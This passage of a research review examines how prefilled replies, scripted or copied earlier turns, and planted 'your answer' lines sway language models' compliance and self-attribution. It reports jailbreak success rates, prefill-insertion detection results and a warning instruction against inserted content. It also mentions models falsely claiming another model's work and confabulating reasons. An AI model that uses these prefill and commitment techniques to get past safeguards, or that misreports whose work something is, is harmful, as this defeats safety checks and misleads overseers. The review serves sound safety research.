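Weng and colleagues also copied conversations from one model into another. Conversations produced with Llama 3.1 succeeded against Mistral 7B on 76 per cent of requests, Qwen2 on 74 per cent and GPT-4o mini on 70 per cent. Direct attacks on those models succeeded on 95 or 96 per cent. Conversations produced with GPT-4o mini succeeded against Mistral on 85 per cent and Qwen1.5 on 64 per cent.

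Most of the effect therefore remained when a different model had written the earlier answers. The drop isn't good evidence that a model's own words have extra influence, because the original attack adapted each conversation to the target's refusals, while the copied conversations were fixed. As with scripted replies, the copied answers appeared in the assistant's turns, with no indication that another model had written them.

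### A harmless question that lowered compliance

Jordan set out to test the door-in-the-face technique, in which a smaller request follows a larger one that was refused. The experiment needed a control for the effect of having any earlier exchange, and this control also tests whether a harmless first question makes a model more compliant.

The final request was always a borderline one. It asked the model to name the institution of a certain kind that best fitted a negative description, and presented this as a matter of opinion. There were 60 such requests, and Jordan put each of them to nine models ten times in each of four conditions:

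- **Direct:** the model received only the final request.
- **Harmless question:** the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution.
- **Related refusal:** the user first asked the model to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the user first made an equally extreme request about a different subject.

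The models wrote all the first replies themselves, and these stayed in the conversation. Two judge models from other companies assessed each final answer without seeing the earlier turns, and Jordan counted an answer as compliant only if both judges did.

| Model | Direct | Harmless question | Related refusal | Unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
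| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

The last column comes from a separate set of conversations, in which the rates for direct requests were within about two points of those shown.

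Answering a harmless question beforehand lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points. The drop was statistically significant in seven. The exceptions, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, rarely complied even when asked directly, so their rates had little room to fall.

In the closest human condition, the safe-driving petition, agreement rose. The petition and the lawn-sign request shared only their subject, as did Jordan's harmless question and the final one. But the model's compliance fell, even though it had generated the earlier answer itself and so met the condition that self-perception theory sets for people.

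Self-perception wouldn't explain the drop of nearly 18 points in compliance even if answering a factual question, like telling a stranger the time, reveals too little to change a self-image. In that case, compliance should have stayed the same. A more likely reason is that the first answer set a neutral, factual tone, which refusing to speculate fits better than naming a culprit. Jordan didn't test this, and it would fit both plain continuation and a tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

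### What happened after a refusal

Refusing an extreme request first made some models more likely to comply with a smaller one and others less likely. Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 36.5 percentage points more often after refusing the extreme version than when asked directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 23 points less often. Compliance rose significantly in four Claude models and fell significantly in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the size nor the age of the model explained the difference.

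Opus 5's compliance rose by 16.8 points even after it refused an unrelated request. If models simply repeated their previous decision, a refusal should have lowered compliance in all of them. Opus 5 fully refused only 57.5 per cent of the related large requests and partly answered many others, but in the conversations with a full refusal, compliance still rose by between 27 and 34 points, depending on how those conversations are weighted.

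All nine models complied more often after refusing a related request than after refusing an unrelated one, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points. Jordan suggests that models follow the reasons given in their own refusals. For example, a model that has declined to call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself. On this account, a model stays consistent with what it said earlier rather than with a general image of itself as helpful or unhelpful. The evidence is indirect, because Jordan didn't vary the wording of the refusals to see whether later answers changed.

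### Why the items limit the result

All 60 requests follow the same pattern, and language models helped to write them. Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four trials, then measured its compliance again for the experiment so that this selection wouldn't distort the comparison. In 53 of the 60 cases, the reason for refusing was that the model didn't know the answer, not that the request was wrong. Because even a fully cooperative answer would do little harm, this result about unsupported opinions may not extend to dangerous instructions.

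Jordan's second experiment suggests that a harmless first question doesn't raise acceptance. For each of six models, it used requests from public safety benchmarks that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most were requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. In the five models with at least 30 requests each, a harmless first question changed compliance by between about −3 and +5 points. These estimates are imprecise because Jordan ran each conversation only once, but they show no sign of a large drop or rise.

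The refusal results didn't hold for benchmark requests either. None of the six models complied significantly more often after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly, though with only 30 requests this could be chance. The type of answer requested mattered far more than the conversation before it. When Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same subject, the models answered 263 of them every time.

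### Reconciling the results

Jordan included all three models that Meincke and colleagues tested, so different models can't explain the conflict between the two experiments. Both used the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini. On that model, Meincke and colleagues' commitment treatment raised the share of requests not refused by 33.1 points, from 32.7 to 65.8 per cent, while Jordan's harmless question lowered compliance by 34.5 points.

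The most obvious remaining difference is the content of the first exchange. In the commitment experiment, the assistant had already done the same kind of task, explaining how to make a chemical. In Jordan's experiment, it had given neutral facts, and the final request called for a different kind of answer. The escalation results also fit this pattern, since requests close to the harmful goal helped more than mild ones. An earlier turn seems to raise acceptance when it is an example of the behaviour the user wants next, not merely because the model answered a harmless request.

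This pattern is compatible with all three explanations for why a model continues in the direction of earlier text. One recipe earlier in the text makes another a likely continuation, and it is also evidence that the assistant gives out recipes in this setting. A model that tries to be consistent would also have a reason to treat similar requests alike. The pattern fits less well with a broad self-image as a helpful assistant, because that self-image would have to carry over from one kind of task to another, as the effect of the scenery petition did in people.

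However, the experiments differed in both the source of the earlier replies and the kind of task. The commitment experiment probably used a scripted first reply about the same kind of task, while Jordan's models generated their own replies about a different kind. The results alone can't rule out that scripted compliance raises acceptance and the model's own answers don't. The kind of task is the more plausible cause, because in the escalation study the models generated most of the earlier answers themselves and the attack still succeeded. But that study didn't test the final request alone with the same number of tries.

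Other differences between the studies could have contributed. Meincke and colleagues counted partial answers as compliance, while Jordan required two judges to agree that the model had fully complied. Meincke and colleagues also turned reasoning on, while Jordan used each company's default settings. Models also refuse the studies' requests for different reasons. An earlier exchange may have a different effect when a model refuses to name the worst airline because it lacks evidence than when it refuses to explain how to make a drug.

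Jordan identifies one missing condition, a harmless first question on an unrelated subject, which would be the nearest counterpart to the 1966 scenery petition. An experiment would also have to vary authorship and the kind of task independently to separate their effects. The same first answer would be either scripted or newly generated, and the first task would be either the same kind as the final request or a different kind.

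## Whether a model can tell that an opening is not its own

Researchers who prefill a reply or script an earlier turn don't usually tell the model that they wrote it. The role marker labels the text as the assistant's, so a model could detect the insertion only from the text itself or from its own internal states. Detection could show in three ways. The model's predictions could change when it reads text it did not generate, it could correctly report the insertion when asked, or it could object unprompted. Some models have one of these abilities without the others, and a model that can identify an insertion may still follow it.

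### More certain when reading its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a change in predictions by measuring entropy, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_v p_v × log p_v

Here v runs over every token that could come next, and p_v is the probability the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

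The assistant-trained Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats results when, for example, one token has a 99.7 per cent chance and one other token has the rest, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. But web pages differ from chatbot replies in much more than authorship, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the model can recognise its own writing.

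A fairer test used replies from five assistant-trained models to the same 20 prompts. Each model read all five sets of replies and was most certain when reading its own. If one model had simply written more predictable prose than the others, all five models should have been most certain about its replies.

The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but it was reading replies from the assistant-trained version, which were not strictly its own. A second experiment avoids this problem by following one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through its training and having each version read text it had generated itself. The base model again showed essentially no gap. After training on example replies, a gap appeared, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Further training on preferences between replies extended the gap to text in the user's turn and to text with no chat format.

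The gap also grew with model size, from close to zero in assistant-trained models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but part of it may have a simpler cause. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token beforehand, so a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a surprise of 6.9 nats. When the researchers added single tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text, the change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

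(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H and H′ are the entropies before and after the added token, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. The model becomes less certain about what follows after a token that is more surprising than expected, and more certain after one that is less surprising. The constant a was similar in the base and assistant-trained models. β was near zero for web text and strongly negative in the chat format, where the assistant-trained model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

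Changing the model's internal record of surprise also changed its entropy, so surprise is probably one of the causes. A model can react to surprise without any representation of who wrote the text. Unusual wording would have the same kind of effect whether the model or someone else wrote it, and very predictable text from someone else might have no effect.

### Comparing an answer with a plan

An inserted opening can also conflict with what the model was about to write. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, an assistant-trained Llama model chose the same food far more often than the base model did. Asvin G. and Lindsey then started its reply to this request with a few words about haggis that the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The model was less certain over the next 300 or so tokens than when the same words followed the request for haggis. This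 happened with all eight subjects they tried, and in the base model the difference was reversed. Because the model had written the words itself, an unfamiliar style can't explain the result.

Researchers asked a model to answer a question and then say whether someone had pre-filled the start of its answer. They wanted to know whether the model's judgment depended on an intention it had formed while reading the question.

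A transformer keeps a cache of intermediate results for each earlier token, and later tokens draw on it through attention. The researchers overwrote the cached results for the user's message with those from a different message, leaving every word of the conversation as it was. They did this in two ways:

- **Creating a false alarm.** The model freely chose a food and wrote about it. The researchers then replaced the cache for "think of a food" with the cache for a request to describe haggis. The model now reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subjects, at one or another point in the reply.
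- **Hiding a real insertion.** The model received the haggis opening after the open request and gave a high probability to the verdict that its answer had been pre-filled. Replacing the cache with the one for the haggis request lowered this probability. Across five subjects, it fell from between 56 and 99 per cent to below 1 per cent in four and to 16 per cent in the other.

The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it has to report, and need not have made it while writing. The verdict also appears to depend on different information from the entropy effect. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the model's internal measures of entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same. When they applied only the remaining part, it reproduced the whole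 effect on the verdict.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the cached results carry both the question and any plan, so swapping them may have made the model check its answer against a different question. An essay on pizza would not fit a request for haggis, whatever the model had planned. The result without a swap is better evidence for a stored plan, because the model identified the haggis opening as inserted even though haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". The test used a single model, and its second half used only subjects where short insertions had already triggered detection reliably.

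### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He pre-filled the reply with a random, unrelated word, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had already computed before the word appeared. To distinguish the two, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity associated with the inserted word to the model's own activity as it processed the sentence. This left the text unchanged but made the model's internal state resemble that of a model that had already represented the word.

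Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often when the pattern for that word was added before it appeared. Adding the pattern for a random other word controlled for the disturbance itself. Adding the right pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, did not produce a similar effect, so the model's judgment depended on its state before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models.

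When the manipulation worked, the model also made up a reason for choosing the word, much as people in choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. In one of Lindsey's two examples it gave the reason confidently, while in the other it said its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

Assistant training seems important for such reports. In a related test, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept without inserting any text, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. No base model correctly identified concepts more often than it raised false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a trained assistant. The reports can also be vague. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on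 large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what.

A random word after an unrelated sentence is easy to detect, though. A pre-filled agreement is fluent, answers the request and resembles an assistant's usual replies to harmless requests.

### Inserted preferences

Harmful openings are a poor test of recognition, because a model that stops continuing one may be refusing the content rather than recognizing that it didn't write the opening. To avoid this, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent games or blockbusters. The study started with 1,527 questions, worded each in seven ways, and kept only those on which a given model always chose the same option. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions remained.

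They then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer, in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** the beginning of the model's reasoning, broken off in mid-sentence. Claude models did not accept inserted text in their hidden reasoning, so there it went into a visible block marked as thinking.
- **Start of the answer:** about the first 25 words of the reply, also broken off.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

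In the main comparison, the tested model had written the inserted text when instructed to argue for that option. The text was therefore close to the model's own style but was not its actual reply.

The researchers measured resistance and detection. A model resisted if its final position did not follow the inserted text. To test detection, they asked the model after its reply whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and required an immediate one-line answer. Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

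Opus 4.5 never flagged a reply that was really its own. Its results for inserted text were:

| Where the text stood | Flagged as inserted | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The middle row is the closest to a pre-filled jailbreak. In about four out of five cases where the model flagged the opening of its answer as not its own, it had still gone along with it. When the pre-filled text was in an earlier turn, the reverse was more common, with the model giving its usual preference in a fresh reply and later stating that all the text was its own.

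Other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89 per cent of inserted reasoning and 66 per cent of inserted answer openings, with few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. Across all models, places and directions of argument, detection accuracy barely correlated with resistance to the insertions (r = 0.08).

Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 only after its reply was complete, so the 28 per cent do not show that the model knew the words were not its own and followed them anyway. It may have worked out the answer when asked, as the cache experiment suggests Llama does, and had no such information while it was writing.

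The delay also gave the model extra evidence, since arguing for blockbusters and then choosing independent games left a visible contradiction. In a separate analysis of why Opus 4.5 flagged earlier turns, it cited a contradiction in half the cases. This evidence should have strengthened the correlation between detection and resistance, so the weak correlation is more striking.

### Style affects detection, preference affects resistance

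Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument, to see what each outcome depends on. Rephrasing multiplied the odds that a model flagged the text by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5, and about 23 for Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash showed no change.

Rephrasing had essentially no effect on resistance, but across the eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued against the model's usual preference.

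This is stronger evidence than the overall correlation, because the researchers changed the wording and left the argument alone. If a model followed an opening because it took the words for its own, it should have followed less often when the words looked less like its own. The Claude models identified the reworded text much more easily, but followed it about as often as before. The self-consistency account could still be right, because the researchers asked about the text only afterwards, and a model may not notice a style while writing that it can identify when asked.

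In the opposite manipulation, the writer of the inserted text had five of the model's real replies to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection fell from 34 to 6 per cent for reasoning and from 35 per cent to zero for answer openings. Resistance also fell, but by less. Better imitation may make text more persuasive as well as harder to identify, so this result doesn't show which effect lowered resistance.

Wang and colleagues also tried 331 more serious questions, about ethics and about whether the model would endorse statements such as a desire for more power. Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning on 87 per cent of these, compared with 49 per cent of the trivial questions. But its detection accuracy, averaged over inserted and genuine text, was 53 per cent on the serious questions, down from 67 per cent on the trivial ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

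When the model objected openly, it blamed a leading question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one case the inserted text said it was wrong to wake a niece for school, and the model explained that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". The choice blindness participants who noticed a changed answer also assumed the error was theirs. These questions are probably a better guide to harmful openings than those about games, and they suggest that a model can firmly reject a passage while still accepting it as its own.

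### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

A model can correctly judge whether text is its own without recognising its own writing. When Opus 4.5 gave reasons for flagging inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97 per cent of the time, mainly the visible thinking block, which it rarely produces for casual questions. For answer openings, it mostly cited an unfamiliar voice, or claims to tastes and sensations that it doesn't have. These reasons may be rationalisations, but the rephrasing experiments confirm that style matters.

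Longer transcripts of models at work contain other clues, such as whether the attempt succeeded. Some models were more likely to claim a programming task as their own if it had. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the repair and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

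Formatting also misled the models. The software that reloaded saved conversations had marked GPT-5.2's messages with tags that people viewing the transcript couldn't see. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as proof that the text wasn't its own. Leaving them in changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points for chat transcripts, but by much less for programming tasks.

These habits make one of the most impressive figures hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 flagged as not its own 88 per cent of transcripts in which the assistant had supposedly sabotaged research or stolen data. Wang and colleagues had no real examples of Opus 4.5 doing such things, so they couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that disowned all bad behaviour, including its own, would do just as well.

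A low score isn't conclusive either. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1 per cent of insertions rewritten in capital letters but 96 per cent of those rewritten in babyish internet slang. Models that seem unable to identify foreign text may be able to when its style differs more from their own.

Opus 4.5 also did worse when the researchers asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks. When it could reason first, its accuracy on inserted reasoning rose to 96 per cent. The rates in the table therefore underestimate how well the model can detect text it didn't write when it has help.

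A record kept outside the model is more dependable than any of these clues. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check on reasoning returned to the newest Claude models uses such a record, a signature on each block. The company's interface verifies the signature, so the check is not evidence that the model itself can recognise its past reasoning.

### Warning the model first

In another condition, Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation that some of the assistant's text might have been inserted. Resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text appeared, and detection rose by 24 to 28 points. The model also overcorrected somewhat. In conversations with a genuine earlier turn, it departed from its previous answer 12 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent without the warning.

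A few sentences of warning beforehand can greatly weaken an inserted opening's influence on Opus 4.5. This isn't clear evidence that models are consistent with what they take to be their own words, because the warning did more than raise a doubt about authorship. It also described insertion as a known attack, used to commit the model to positions it wouldn't endorse, and included the instruction to "refuse to be steered by content that wasn't yours".

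A model that treats the opening as evidence about its situation would also give less weight to text from an attacker, and a model that simply follows instructions would obey the warning. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a second, equally stern warning to distrust the earlier text because it might contain mistakes. If resistance rose just as much, the increase would not be due to the information about who wrote the opening.

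### Objecting unprompted

Models hardly ever mention an insertion unprompted. Wang and colleagues copied 198 conversations from public collections and, in most copies, replaced one of the assistant's replies, usually with another model's text. They then asked 14 models to continue helping with the task. For every model, fewer than 1 per cent of continuations mentioned tampering.

In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one reply with an unrelated passage about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 continued the original conversation without mentioning the passage. When asked directly how likely it was that someone had inserted that reply, it put the chance at 100 per cent.

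Some models can identify foreign text when asked. In a test on the same conversations, each model rated the chance that a given reply came from a different source than the rest. Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4.1 Mini did so only 34 per cent of the time, so it tended to rate the originals higher. None of the 14 models had taken part in the original conversations, so the test measures whether a model notices a change of voice between replies, rather than whether it recognises its own.

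Models object more readily to a passage's content than to its origin. In about 48 per cent of cases with the transcripts of sabotage and theft, Opus 4.5 acknowledged unprompted that the earlier actions had been wrong, while most models did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Models more often just stopped, and GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94 per cent of cases and the older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58 per cent.

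Newer models haven't improved steadily at resisting prefills. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes it as slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 remarked far more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Noticing a test isn't the same as noticing inserted text, but together these findings are another sign that awareness of an artificial situation doesn't automatically protect a model.

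### Following an opening without recognising oneself

Prefilling also works on models that do not distinguish their own text from other people's. Kwon found that harmful text depended on the opening about as much in a small base model as in its chat version, and the base models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested showed essentially no sign of recognising their own text.

Some models that show little sign of detecting inserted text also tend to go along with it. The entropy gap was close to zero in the group of models that included the small, assistant-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Kwon's experiment, that model almost stopped refusing harmful requests after a short pre-filled agreement. Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged inserted preferences and followed most of them.

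So a model can depend heavily on an opening while showing little or no self-recognition. This conclusion combines results from studies that mostly used different models. Kwon's base models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while those in the entropy study had 32 and 70 billion. The studies also measured entropy on chat replies, verdicts about games, and harmful answers to dangerous requests, which may not reflect a single ability, and no study has measured all three in the same model.

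The small assistant-trained models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because poor self-recognition could make it easier to commit a model to a position. A model that can't distinguish its own words from inserted ones might treat everything in the assistant's turn as its own, just as people who didn't notice that their answer had been switched went on to defend the new one.

That objection is weaker for base models. Kwon's base models had no assistant turn to mark any passage as their own, but they still followed the opening.

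## Whether a model sticks to text more when it is called its own

A model that can't detect an inserted passage may still respond to being told who wrote it. Researchers can therefore test self-attribution by keeping a text the same and changing only its stated author. The choice blindness studies didn't do this with people, but two studies have done it with language models. In one, the single model tested this way favoured an earlier answer only when the prompt presented it as the model's own. In the other, all eight models adopted a planted answer more often when the prompt attributed it to them than to another AI. The two language-model studies used factual questions and moral dilemmas, and neither tested harmful requests.

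### An earlier answer credited to another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another language model, and gave a final answer. The researchers had made up the advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and had a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The model could see its first answer in half of the conversations, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

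The model's final answer differed from its first one 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Visible answers changed only after contrary advice, which overturned 39.2 per cent of them, compared with 85.0 per cent of hidden ones. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new information.

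The researchers then left the first answer in the model's own turn but said in the next user message that another language model of similar size had given it. The model departed from a visible answer 33.2 per cent of the time and from a hidden one 31.3 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. The bias had disappeared, although the model had generated the answer and the role marker still labelled it as the assistant's.

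Two further experiments make simpler explanations less likely. If the model merely copied whatever answer it saw, it would have copied wrong answers too. On an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, and its real answers 8.8 per cent of the time. The bias also remained when the prompt contained the latitudes of 400 invented cities, so it doesn't arise just because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training.

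When they could see their first answer, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed it less often, by 15 to 25 points. Kumaran and colleagues describe changing the answer's stated author only for the main task, so it is less certain that the effect depends on authorship in these models.

The Gemma result is roughly the opposite of what a model weighing evidence should produce. Suppose a model is 75 per cent sure of an answer. Its own earlier answer should add nothing, because it came from the same knowledge. If an independent model with 75 per cent accuracy gives the same answer, Bayes' rule raises the figure to 90 per cent:

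(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9

Gemma gave weight to its own answer and apparently none to the other model's. But the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which was a reason to ignore its answer. A fairer comparison would describe the other model as being as accurate as Gemma.

The result also counts against the simplest version of plain continuation, in which only the earlier words matter. But a model may have learned from ordinary writing that people tend to repeat themselves when asked again, and feel freer to correct others. It could reproduce that pattern without any tendency to be consistent with itself. A base model would be a useful comparison.

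### Planted answers to moral dilemmas

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) attributed answers to models that had never given them. They asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital bed first. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each number. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose probabilities aren't available, they estimated them from 20 replies.

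They then asked again, adding a line that said an earlier answer had been a different number from the one the model preferred. They attributed this answer to the model itself, the user or another AI assistant. They counted a model as adopting the planted answer if it now gave that number a higher probability than its original choice.

| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
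|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |

All eight models adopted an answer more often when it was supposedly their own than when it came from another AI. The gap was 31 to 74 percentage points in the three models that Wang and Koch call older, and 5 to 27 points in the five they call newer. Those labels are loose, since DeepSeek-V3.2 came out about a year after Phi-4.

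The gap is smaller partly because the newer group resisted planted answers from any source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still adopted answers presented as its own almost three times as often as those presented as another AI's. Calling the answer the model's own raised the odds of adoption roughly fourfold in Qwen-3.7-Max, about the same as in DeepSeek-V3.2. So newer models are much less likely to adopt a planted answer, but it's less clear that the answer's supposed source affects them less.

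GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 adopted the user's answer far more often than another AI's. Self-consistency alone can't explain this difference, because neither answer was the model's own. These models must also have given some weight to the source, either as evidence or out of deference to the user. In GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, the user and the other AI had nearly the same influence.

Wang and Koch also compared the false memory with other ways of presenting the same number. GPT-5.4 adopted the number in 12.4 per cent of trials when the prompt presented it as the model's previous answer, but in 84.8 per cent when the prompt instructed the model to consider that position carefully. The other four newer models also responded more to the instruction than to the false memory, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 responded more to the false memory. The newer models may have read the instruction as a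 hint about which answer the user wanted.

The planted answer appeared in the user's message, so nothing in the assistant's turn supported the claim that the model had given it. Gemma, by contrast, disregarded an answer in its own turn once the user attributed that answer to another model. In both studies, the user's false statement about authorship changed what the models did.

### The word "your"

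The line crediting an answer to the model began with "Note that your", so its effect might have come from the instruction to take note rather than the claim of ownership. To find out, Wang and Koch tested every combination of including and omitting "Note that" and "your" on 20 of the dilemmas. The version with neither phrase gave the earlier response without saying whose it was, so it served as the control.

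| Wording | GPT-4o | Qwen-3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| "Note that" and "your" | 80.6% | 32.5% |
| "Your" only | 24.2% | 35.8% |
| "Note that" only | 13.3% | not stated separately |
| Neither | 10.8% | 10.0% |

The wording made little difference in the other two models Wang and Koch tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. When they combined the results from all four models, removing "your" significantly reduced adoption but removing "Note that" did not, and they concluded that the effect depends on "your".

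That conclusion fits Qwen-3.7-Max well but GPT-4o less well, because GPT-4o needed both phrases. Removing "Note that" lowered its rate by 56 points. The combined test understates this drop because GPT-4o had only 31 trials with the full wording, where its rate was highest, and 120 with each of the others. It is safer to conclude that a claim of ownership can matter, but how much depends on the model and the rest of the sentence.

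With the neutral wording, which named no author, GPT-4o adopted 10.8 per cent of answers on these 20 dilemmas, compared with 12.9 per cent when they were credited to another AI. For Qwen-3.7-Max, both figures were 10.0 per cent. Crediting an answer to another AI therefore didn't make the models less likely to adopt it than naming no author, so the difference between authors comes from the models being more likely to adopt answers called their own.

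One line of text can change which model a language model identifies with. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" with good and bad words. Without being told which model it was, GPT-4o showed no clear preference, favouring GPT on 52.7 per cent of items. The figure rose to 94.3 per cent when the instructions identified the model as ChatGPT and fell to 0.2 per cent when they identified it as Gemini. These results make it less surprising that a model would accept a false statement about its past, although the experiment tested names and not who wrote a passage.

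### Holding on after a counterargument

Wang and Koch next tested whether a planted answer survived a challenge. Whenever a model had adopted one, they presented the dilemma again with the same line about the earlier answer and added an argument for the model's original choice. Six of the eight models still favoured the planted answer in 26 to 42 per cent of these trials. The figure was 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86 per cent for Qwen-2.5.

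The stated author no longer made a difference at this stage. For GPT-4o, the rates for the three stated authors were all about 24 per cent, within a percentage point of each other. The paper concluded that what makes a model take up a position is separate from what makes it keep that position, and compared the second effect to commitment in people.

The comparison with human commitment is doubtful because the challenge was a separate call to the model. The prompt repeated the claim about an earlier answer but left out the reply in which the model had adopted and justified it, so the model had no record of its own commitment to defend. The test measured how often the same planted line still worked when a counterargument followed it.

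Selection could also have hidden an effect of authorship. GPT-4o adopted nearly all the answers credited to itself but only about 25 of those credited to another AI. It was probably already fairly inclined to give those 25, so it should have been more likely to keep them. If it kept the answers credited to itself just as often, despite being less inclined to give them on average, calling them its own may still have made it more likely to keep them.

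Even where ownership had an effect, Kumaran and colleagues, like Wang and Koch, tested only whether a model gave the same answer when asked the same question twice. This is closer to Jordan's suggestion that models stay consistent with the reasons in an earlier refusal than to a change in self-image, which would have to carry over to a new and larger request.

### Essays written by choice or on demand

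An experiment on GPT-4o came closer to testing that kind of carry-over. In studies of cognitive dissonance, people often move towards a view after writing an essay for it, particularly if they feel they chose to write it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four scales. Control conversations contained an essay about the normal distribution. Before the ratings, the prompt told the model to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions.

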